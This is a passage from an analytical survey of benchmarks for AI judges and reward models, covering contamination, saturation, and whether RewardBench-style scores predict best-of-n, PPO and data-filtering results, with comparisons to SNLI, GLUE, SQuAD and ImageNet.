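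Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, a little over a year after RewardBench. (ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *RewardEval*.) Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, partly because the prompts are harder and partly because a judge has three wrong responses to beat instead of one. If a judge is right on 92% of pairs and its mistakes are unrelated, it picks the right response with probability 0.92³, or about 78%, so the format alone would lower its score by 14 points. Mistakes on the same prompt are probably related, which makes the real effect smaller.

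### Contamination as a rival explanation

If reward models were trained on RewardBench's items or very similar ones, their rising scores would not show that they had become better judges. Tan and colleagues suggest that such training is the likely reason for scores of up to 97% on the Reasoning section. Many developers train reward models on PRM800K, a large collection of mathematics solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong, and RewardBench's mathematics pairs come from the same source.

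The suggestion is plausible, but Tan and colleagues did not test it. Another possible explanation is that the right and wrong mathematics solutions present their answers in different formats. A model could use the format to score well on those pairs without having seen any of the test items.

Malik and colleagues found a less direct sign of trouble when they compared models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The two scores matched less closely for existing reward models than for models they had trained themselves. They see this as possible "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. Such tuning can happen without contamination, since a developer who repeatedly keeps whichever version of a model scores best will also end up fitting the benchmark. But models that one team trains with one method may also score more consistently for reasons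 unrelated to tuning.

The method that Madaan and colleagues used would help to settle the question. Researchers would need access to the preference data behind a reward model, so that they could compare its accuracy on RewardBench pairs that overlap with that data and pairs that don't. They would have to check for overlap in the responses as well as the prompts, because training on a prompt alone doesn't teach a model which response is supposed to be better. RewardBench 2 reduces the risk of overlap by using mostly prompts that had not appeared in earlier datasets, and its builders checked all the prompts against 20 common tests of language models. These steps don't prevent developers from later training on RewardBench 2 itself.

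### Is RewardBench 2 already saturated?

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) describes LLMBar and RewardBench 2 as "approaching saturation". However, a Stanford lab's benchmark catalogue lists RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, with the entry "Saturation status: No", based on results for 188 systems. The catalogue doesn't give its criteria for saturation.

The two statements may be about different things. Wen and colleagues tested five judges on individual pairs, and they seem to have used only the part of RewardBench 2 about precise instructions. In the benchmark's normal format, judges pick the best of four responses, and their scores are much lower. An accuracy of 87% on pairs would correspond to about 66% on sets of four if the mistakes were independent. The highest score in that domain among the top judges that Malik and colleagues list is 66.3%. The same judge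 could therefore score close to the ceiling on pairs but far below it on sets of four.

The saturation index, S, can also class the benchmark as saturated or unsaturated, depending on whether the formula uses n or its square root. The five best judges on that list score between 79.5% and 84.1%. If the 1,865 prompts are treated as one test, S is about 0.73 with the square root of n, just over the threshold for saturation, and practically zero with the full n. The calculation is rough because the overall score averages six domains of different sizes, but it shows how a benchmark can count as saturated when its best judge still gets 16% wrong.

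The domains give a more useful picture than the average. Here are the highest scores among the leading judges in the published results:

| Domain | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Focus | 98.4% |
| Safety | 96.9% |
| Ties | 90.6% |
| Math | 89.8% |
| Factuality | 87.2% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3% |

Focus and Safety, which together contain half the prompts, are close to their ceilings. Precise Instruction Following has more room for improvement, but it has only 160 prompts, so a gap of several points between two judges could easily be noise. Most future gains in the average will have to come from the four smaller or harder domains. As with GLUE, the average gives small domains the same weight as large ones.

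### Three harder tests

The newest judge benchmarks differ in what they ask for, as well as in difficulty. IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions with several constraints each, and a judge has to rank about seven responses to each instruction. People checked most of the responses against every constraint. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. An invented example shows the rule:

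| Response | Under 100 words | Uses bullet points | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |

A is better than both B and C. B and C each meet a constraint that the other misses, so the benchmark doesn't rank them. This avoids deciding whether length matters more than tone.

The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts every pair in the right order and 0 if it is right as often as wrong. With a list of the constraints to check, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. If there were no ties, Gemini would be ordering about 80% of the pairs correctly and people about 88%. The human baseline comes from new annotators who followed the same procedure as the original ones. They had more training than GLUE's crowdworkers, who trained on 20 examples, so passing this baseline would be a greater achievement than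 passing GLUE's.

Dedicated reward models did much worse. They can't use a list of constraints, so Wen and colleagues asked them to score each response as a whole. The best was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the published RewardBench 2 results but reached a correlation of only 0.133 here, equivalent to putting about 57% of pairs in the right order. The missing list explains little of this, because Gemini 3 Flash still scored 0.513 without it. All the responses to an instruction come from one model, and the annotators removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality, so a reward model that mostly recognises good writing has little basis for ranking them. This suggests that the top score on one judge benchmark shouldn't be treated as a measure of judging in general.

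*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of AI agents, which complete tasks by calling software tools in a certain order. Five models produced sequences of tool calls. A program graded each sequence on four criteria by comparing it with a reference sequence, and six judges graded the same sequences. On hard requests, when the judges could not see the reference, each judge agreed with the program between 77% and 82% of the time by the benchmark's measure, whatever its size.

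In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, this looks like stagnation. Verma and colleagues call it a structural ceiling that larger models can't overcome, but two features of the design make that conclusion uncertain. First, they made the requests harder by making them vaguer, but kept the same reference sequence. If a vague request allows several good sequences, a judge can disagree with the program and still be right. Second, the agreement measure gives partial credit. For each criterion, it is 1 minus the distance between the judge's grade and the program's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that gave every sequence full marks would therefore score the average grade the program gave. If that average is 75%, a judge that scores 80% is only five points better than one that always gives full marks.

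*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) again compares AI judges with human preferences, in seven languages. In each of its 2,205 comparisons, a person said which of two responses was better, or that they tied, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best of the 12 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people 68.8% of the time. The other 11, mostly models from 2025 or earlier, did no better than the 66.0% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer for each language and criterion.

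Much of the difficulty suggested by those scores probably comes from ties. People declared a tie in 94.6% of the safety comparisons and 72.4% of the truthfulness comparisons, and judges predict ties far less often than people do. On a measure that gives equal weight to the three possible answers, Gemini scored 49.4 and the constant answer 28.3, so the judge does recognise differences between responses. The ceiling is also unknown. Only one person labelled each comparison, and a second reviewed it without labelling it independently, so the data don't show how often two people would agree. If they would agree about 75% of the time, the best judge is already close to the ceiling.

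Newer tests often lack a measure of how well humans agree. GLUE and SuperGLUE had human baselines, however imperfect, so researchers could at least see when systems passed them. For the many items in JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 that have checkable answers, 100% is a reasonable ceiling. It isn't a reasonable ceiling for a benchmark of preferences, where researchers need repeated labels to tell whether a judge has reached the limit of human agreement or stagnated below it.

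### The speed of the two cycles

Systems took about four years to reach roughly 93% on SNLI. A system passed the human baseline on GLUE in a little over a year, and on SuperGLUE in less than two. Scores on RewardBench's Reasoning section were near the ceiling within about a year, and scores on JudgeBench rose from 51% for GPT-4o to roughly 94% for the best judge in less than two years. Judge benchmarks are therefore approaching their ceilings much faster than SNLI did, but at about the same speed as GLUE and SuperGLUE.

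The likely reason is that GLUE and the judge benchmarks both measure something that general-purpose models improve at without specific effort. Most of the early systems tested on SNLI were designed for entailment. GLUE's scores jumped because of BERT and its successors, which had learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Judges likewise improve whenever their underlying language models do, at a pace that benchmark builders can't control.

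SuperGLUE and RewardBench 2 also arrived at similar intervals, each a little over a year after its predecessor. Most of the field moved together to SuperGLUE, a single successor with a single leaderboard. But judges now have separate tests for instructions, tool use, languages and many other purposes, and the leader on one can score close to chance on another. This makes it harder for a developer to tune a judge to one number, but anyone who needs a judge must now decide which benchmark resembles the intended use.

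## Whether a higher score predicts better results in use

A benchmark has predictive validity if systems that score higher on it also do better at the task they are meant for. The scores don't have to be high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers often don't need a perfectly accurate reward model to train a good language model. But someone who picks a judge from a leaderboard needs the higher-ranked judges to work better than the lower-ranked ones.

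### Entailment systems outside their own corpus

PASCAL's organisers warned in 2005 that scores on their dataset would not directly predict performance in any application. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a less demanding test, which was whether systems that do well on one entailment corpus also do well on another. They trained successful systems on one corpus and tested them on others, and most failed to generalise. BERT did better than the rest but still failed on SICK.

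Unfamiliar subject matter can't easily explain that failure, since SICK and SNLI both consist mostly of captions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from different labelling conventions. SNLI's writers assumed that both sentences described the same photograph, while SICK's workers labelled pairs produced partly by rules. A system that has learned one convention can lose points under the other without being any worse at inference. But its users would still see lower accuracy, because real applications have their own conventions.

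The entailment "engines" that PASCAL hoped for were eventually used as checkers. To check a summary, a developer treats the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Fact-checking works the same way, with evidence as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. Early results on summaries were poor. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the trouble to length, because models trained on single-sentence premises had to read whole news articles. Comparing the sentences of the summary and the article one pair at a time made the same kind of model competitive. The models had a useful ability, but their benchmark scores did not show that it would fail on long documents.

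### One set of scores, three uses

Developers use the scores of reward models in at least three ways, and each depends on something different.

In best-of-n selection, only the highest-scoring response to each prompt matters. A judge can rank the other responses in any order without doing harm.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. As this cycle repeats with the changed model, the responses drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of pairs and errs only by preferring flattery. This does little damage in best-of-n if the language model rarely flatters, but reinforcement learning can make flattery common. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues (2025) that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary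 among the responses to a prompt. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly, but by tiny margins, gives the language model little to learn from.

When developers filter training data, they often put the responses to many prompts into one pool and keep those with the highest scores. Scores then have to be comparable between prompts, which accuracy on pairs doesn't measure. Here is an invented example with two prompts and four responses:

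| Prompt | Response | Human rating | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Judge Y gives the same scores as judge X, plus 4 points for every response to prompt 2. Both judges rank A above B and C above D, so both have 100% accuracy and make the same best-of-n choices. But a developer who keeps the top-scoring half of the pool would keep A and B using judge X, with an average rating of 3.5, and C and D using judge Y, with an average of 1.5.

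Bradley–Terry training does nothing to prevent this, because only score differences within a prompt affect its penalty.

### Picking the best of several answers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested judges on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. The main judge, GPT-5, scored every response from 0 to 100. Across all the responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Landesberg then measured how much the judge helped with the actual choice:

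recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a perfect judge picks the 0.90 response, and a random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that scores all four the same leaves the choice to chance, so its recovery is 0%. GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21%.

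The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference). GPT-5's scores often showed which prompts had received good answers, but this doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, compared with 16% in the reference scores.

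On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. However, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench only compare responses to the same prompt, so they avoid the problem of variation between prompts. However, they are more exposed to inflated scores from easy comparisons. Landesberg found that adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating similar responses. RewardBench's easiest subset, which pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with those from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, could inflate a judge's score in the same way.

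Landesberg also compared five judges on about 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the correlation within prompts swaps Claude and GPT-4.1-mini. In this small comparison, the criticised overall correlation therefore predicted which judge would help most, although it was misleading about how much a judge would help. The reference scores came from an earlier project, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are only a proxy for quality.

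Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of whether benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small language model at an early stage of its training, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. Then 113 reward models each picked the response they rated best. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor. The Math domain predicted results in mathematics and programming well, while Focus and Ties predicted less, perhaps because none of the seven tests needed those skills.

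This is strong evidence, but it comes from responses generated by one relatively weak model. Malik and colleagues also tried three better models, which answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model made little difference, so they kept the weakest. That makes sense for an experiment, but developers who apply best-of-n to a strong model will mostly be choosing between good responses, and the correlation of 0.87 was not measured in that situation.

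### Training on a reward model's scores

Testing a reward model by training with it is expensive, and the result also depends on the training method. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind IF-RewardBench, made the problem manageable in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by using artificial preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one reward model as true human preference and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Repeating this with each model as the true preference gave 90 combinations.

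For each combination, they compared a language model optimised with the copy to one optimised with the "true" reward model:

result = (true reward with copy − true reward at start) / (true reward with original − true reward at start)

A result of 1 means that the copy was as useful as the original, and 0 means that optimisation achieved nothing. The copies' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with their results at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method of reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call this relationship "positive but weak" in their conference slides, though correlations of this size are usually considered moderate to strong. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results.

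The experiment probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, whereas real reward models also differ in what they systematically overrate. However, developers normally penalize a model for moving far from its starting point, to limit the damage from a flawed reward model, and the PPO runs had no such penalty.

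Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's only fault were random noise. Suppose that true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_r, and that the reward model adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ / σ_r) / π

real share of any gain in score = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

| Noise compared with true reward | Accuracy on pairs | Real share of a gain in score |
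|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 85% | 80% |
| Equally large | 75% | 50% |
| Twice as large | 65% | 20% |

In some of the best-of-n experiments, true reward kept rising as the researchers selected more strongly for a high score. In others it fell, even though the reward models were similarly accurate, so a developer needs to know more than a model's accuracy. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, because it would only make true reward rise more slowly than the score. A likelier cause is that the reward models gave their highest scores to certain kinds of bad response, which were then chosen more often under strong selection.

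The choice of test items made some difference. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired a very good response with a middling one, presumably because the language model soon stops producing bad responses during training. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly.

### A test with human voters

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used real people. This paper introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark with one half based on checkable answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. To find out which of its measures mattered, the researchers ran an experiment with nine reward models that scored well on RewardBench:

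1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. Its favourite became the chosen response, and another, from a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of scoring new responses as it goes.
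4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the checkable half of PPE and the Arena score of the language model trained with it.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
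| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement, including Nemotron, by far the largest. With a 44-point gap between the best and worst results, voters would prefer the better model about 56% of the time.

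Among these nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a *worse* result. This is a problem for a benchmark that developers were using to choose reward models, but it doesn't mean that RewardBench was useless. All nine came from near the top of its leaderboard, and a test that can tell good models from bad ones can easily fail to rank models that are all good. Developers had also had time to tune their reward models to RewardBench.

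Plain accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the outcome best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 77% between their evaluations and the outcome. They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, which they attribute to a language model's ability to exploit any weak spot during training.

With nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category with the same nine outcomes, so the best combinations probably did well partly by luck. In such a small sample, a single reward model can change a correlation considerably. Calculated from the rounded figures in the table, the correlation between accuracy on checkable answers and Arena scores falls from about 0.6 to about 0.3 without Athene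 70B. PPE's votes and the outcome both came from Chatbot Arena, so PPE suits developers who want to please Arena's visitors, but not necessarily others.

### When a better reward model trains a worse model

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and measured each trained model's average score on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned by DPO from preference data that the researchers also used for their reward models, scored 60.3. The 17 reward models fall into three groups:

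| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that match the Tulu model in origin and training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 5 with a different origin or different training prompts | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

Within the first group, the choice of reward model made almost no difference. The language model trained with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark reached 60.2, and the one trained with a reward model that scored 68.5 reached 59.8. This fits the survey's point that a good language model doesn't require a near-perfect reward model.

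The last group of five reward models includes the one with the highest benchmark score and the best best-of-n result, yet PPO with it raised the Tulu model's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Three of the five had Llama 8B Instruct as their base, and the other two had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. A second setting of the training penalty didn't close the gap. It is unclear why these mismatches do so much harm in PPO and so little in best-of-n. A reward model with the same origin as the language model may be better at scoring the new kinds of response that appear during training.

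Correlations calculated from the published scores show how much the overall picture depends on the three reward models that were bad on purpose:

| Correlation of RewardBench 2 with | All 17 reward models | Without the 3 bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n result | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Result after PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

No developer would use a reward model trained on reversed preferences, so the second column is closer to a real decision. The benchmark was still a useful guide for best-of-n, but for PPO, choosing the reward model with the highest score would have been worse than choosing one of the 14 at random. The negative relationship for PPO comes entirely from the mismatched group, and there is no clear relationship among the other models. The first RewardBench gives a similar result (−0.81 without the same three models), so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

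Malik and colleagues sensibly conclude that, for training, developers should apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Selecting data across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's *Poolwise*, which also includes the tests with wrong prompts, shows that the pattern in the four-response example also occurs in real data. The researchers trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. All the versions learned how responses to the same prompt differed in rating. One version also learned the average rating of each prompt's responses, and another did not. The researchers then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

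| Size and version | Accuracy on pairs | Average rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, with averages | 75.3% | 0.118 higher than without averages |
| 1.7 billion parameters, without averages | 76.1% | – |
| 0.6 billion parameters, with averages | 73.4% | 0.095 higher than without averages |
| 0.6 billion parameters, without averages | 74.2% | – |

At each size, the more accurate version was ahead by less than one point but selected worse responses in all five repetitions. A third version, which learned averages that the researchers had shuffled between prompts, also selected worse responses than the version with the correct averages.

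In another experiment, they took six published reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, so accuracy on RewardBench would stay the same. But the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores had selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, and random selection would have given 2.83.

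However, a developer may not want a higher average rating. Subtracting the averages moved selections away from prompts whose responses had high ratings. These may often be the easier prompts, and a model trained only on easy prompts could miss the training it needs most. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models trained on data filtered with and without the subtraction. Their results show that pair accuracy can be a poor guide to the ratings of a selected set, but not that the set with higher ratings trains a better model.

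### Judges that meet newer models

A judge's results can also change because the responses it evaluates change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using models they had trained specifically as judges. They divided language models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model.

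The researchers trained three base models in three ways on solutions from the weaker group, and all nine resulting judges were less accurate on pairs from the stronger group. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the judges were out of date, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. A fairer comparison tests judges trained on old and new solutions on the same pairs. Training on the stronger group's solutions improved accuracy on that group's pairs in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge, though the gains were minimal with one of the three training methods. The newer judges also did nearly as well as the old ones on the weaker group's solutions, and sometimes better.

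Nearly all the judges did worse on questions missing from their training data, even when the solutions came from familiar models. Entailment systems similarly did worse on unfamiliar corpora. The result also means that a judge can become less useful while its score on a fixed benchmark stays the same, because the benchmark's responses come from models that were available when the responses were collected.

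### What the reported correlations rest on

Benchmark builders have responded to these problems by checking their scores against results in use. PPE and RewardBench 2 both include such checks. In slides on *RMB*, a benchmark with more than 18,000 preference pairs, researchers at Fudan University report that a reward model's RMB score correlates positively with the quality of models trained with it, and that its RewardBench score correlates poorly. They also report that testing whether a reward model can pick the best of several responses is generally a better predictor than testing it on pairs. These checks are an advance on the entailment benchmarks, whose builders mostly argued that entailment should matter for applications without measuring whether the scores mattered.

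But a benchmark with a high correlation in one experiment may not have it in another, and the experiments so far are alike in an important way:

| Experiment | Reward models | Language model | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | 10 artificial | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | The same 10 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Another reward model | 0.64 |
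| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-n | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Seven tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Nine tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without the bad ones |

Every row involves a single language model with 8 billion parameters, and all of these models belong to the Llama family or derive from it. The evidence is therefore narrower than the number of reward models suggests. Testing 113 reward models with one language model gives a precise answer for that language model, but little information about how much the answer would change with a different one. Many of the 113 are also variants that one team trained with different settings. Since the origin of the language model made such a difference in PPO, repeating the experiments with other language models would be more informative than adding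 reward models.

The correlations also can't be compared with each other. The experiments measure success differently, and a high correlation is easier to achieve when the reward models vary widely in quality, as the three bad ones in the PPO experiment show. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.87 in one experiment may be no better than one with 0.77 in another.

Frick and colleagues limited their experiment to nine reward models because of the cost, and few developers could afford even that. Testing judges with best-of-n is much cheaper. A developer can generate several responses to each of a few hundred typical prompts with the language model they intend to use, have two or three high-scoring judges choose the best response to each, and have people check the choices. Reinforcement learning has no equally cheap test, because the mistakes that matter may appear only after training has changed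 the model.

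## How far the comparison between the two histories holds

The argument that judge benchmarks are repeating the history of entailment benchmarks has four premises:

1. The test sets contain cues that predict the gold label.
2. Judges that developers trained or chose on such data use the cues.
3. Accuracy on the benchmark therefore overstates how well they judge.
4. Scores reach the ceiling before the ability is secure, and the next benchmark goes the same way.

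The evidence for all four steps of the argument is strong for SNLI and its successors. But AI judges differ from entailment systems in ways that could make any of the steps fail, and entailment may be an unusually bad precedent.

### Cues that people care about

In a preference benchmark, unlike in SNLI, a cue may be part of what the benchmark should measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with how they rate those responses. Length was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings, and the survey of stated values didn't cover it. For the same prompt, model and position, a response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points on average. The association was stronger for long prompts and much weaker, at 1.84 points, in later turns of the conversations, where both responses came from the same model.

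If a benchmark's labels record people's preferences, and those preferences are associated with length, a judge that favours longer responses is partly predicting what it should. But the association doesn't show that people like length itself. Longer responses may contain more useful information, and a judge that also rewards padding would then do well on the benchmark for a bad reason.

This defence doesn't apply when a program or an answer key supplies the labels. A solution's format doesn't affect whether its answer is correct, so the box command in RewardBench's mathematics pairs is plainly an artifact.

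Reward models can gain an advantage from the source of a test's labels as well as from style. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that GPT-4 determined some of the labels in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

The cues researchers have found in judge benchmarks are weaker than SNLI's. Surface features predict the right response in 62.4% of pairs in both versions of RewardBench. These features reveal the answer for about 25% of the pairs, by the same rough calculation that gave about 50% for SNLI's hypotheses. This comparison somewhat favors the judge benchmarks, because the SNLI classifier could learn from individual words in 550,000 examples, while the judge predictors used only features such as length and punctuation. Still, cues this weak can't by themselves explain an accuracy of 95%.

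### Judges without a matching training set

Unlike the systems tested on SNLI, judges normally have no training set from the same source as the test, so a cue can help them only if they already have a matching bias. Reward models do have such biases, because they learn from preference data with similar cues. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a training method that targets shortcuts such as response length, vocabulary variety and flattery of the user. A reward model trained this way on eight public datasets scored 98.7% on RewardBench's Chat section but 68.3% on Chat Hard, where the wrong response is often the more polished one. Chat Hard may be harder in other ways too, but the 30-point gap suggests that these biases are difficult to remove.

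The clearest evidence that cues can influence prompted judges comes from the label-swapping experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues. But ordinary benchmark pairs don't have such labels, so the experiments don't show that cues explain the judges' high scores.

Developers can also give cues influence just when they choose judges by benchmark score. Suppose ten judges are equally able and differ only in how strongly they favor short responses. The shorter response is right in 59.7% of RewardBench's pairs, so the judges that favor short responses most will tend to score highest, even though none of them trained on the benchmark.

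Models that reason before answering may depend less on cues. The evidence for this is thin, since the one reasoning model in the noun-deletion experiments gave mixed results.

### Old failures and new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers often cite the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them. His main example is SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system answers a question by selecting words from a passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that automatically added sentences could mislead the best systems of the time but not people. Later papers cited this as a weakness of "current" systems, although newer ones did much better. The scores below measure, out of 100, how much a system's answer overlaps with the correct one.

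| System | Year | Original SQuAD | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The added sentences lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 points in the first version and XLNet's by 20. The weakness had shrunk by about half in two years but hadn't disappeared.

Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Yet BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's Winograd puzzles when it had few examples to learn from, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

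Research on judges similarly lags behind the newest models. The larger label-swapping study appeared in 2026 but covered only older models. GPT-4o's poor result on JudgeBench in 2024 is no reason to distrust a current judge that scores about 94% on the same benchmark.

Bowman also argues that scores on tests built from a model's failures are meaningless as measures of ability. BERT scored zero on the ANLI items that writers had chosen because they fooled it, and a careful annotator would also score zero on a test made only of items where they had disagreed with the majority. The below-chance results on LLMBar's adversarial pairs therefore don't show how often judges fail in ordinary use.

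Researchers have to retest the claim that accuracy overstates ability for each generation of judges. The claim is still relevant, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly recent judge, missed nearly half of the meaningful edits to scientific claims.

### A milder precedent

Other benchmarks have aged better than SNLI. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images, then tested existing models on them. Here are four of the models:

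| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across the models, but their ranking hardly changed. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably a little harder.

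Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained most of the drop. The replication team had tried to match the new images to the old ones in difficulty, using the share of annotators who accepted each image's label. With only a few annotators per image, some images received a high share by luck and were less clear than they seemed. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remain unexplained.

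SQuAD did even better. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions about Wikipedia passages, using nearly the same procedure as the original, and tested more than 100 systems. The old and new scores differed by an average of 1.5 points. On other kinds of text, the systems lost an average of 3.8 points (newspaper articles), 14.0 (Reddit posts) and 17.4 (Amazon reviews), while people lost no more than 3.0. But a system's score on the original test still predicted its score on each new one well.

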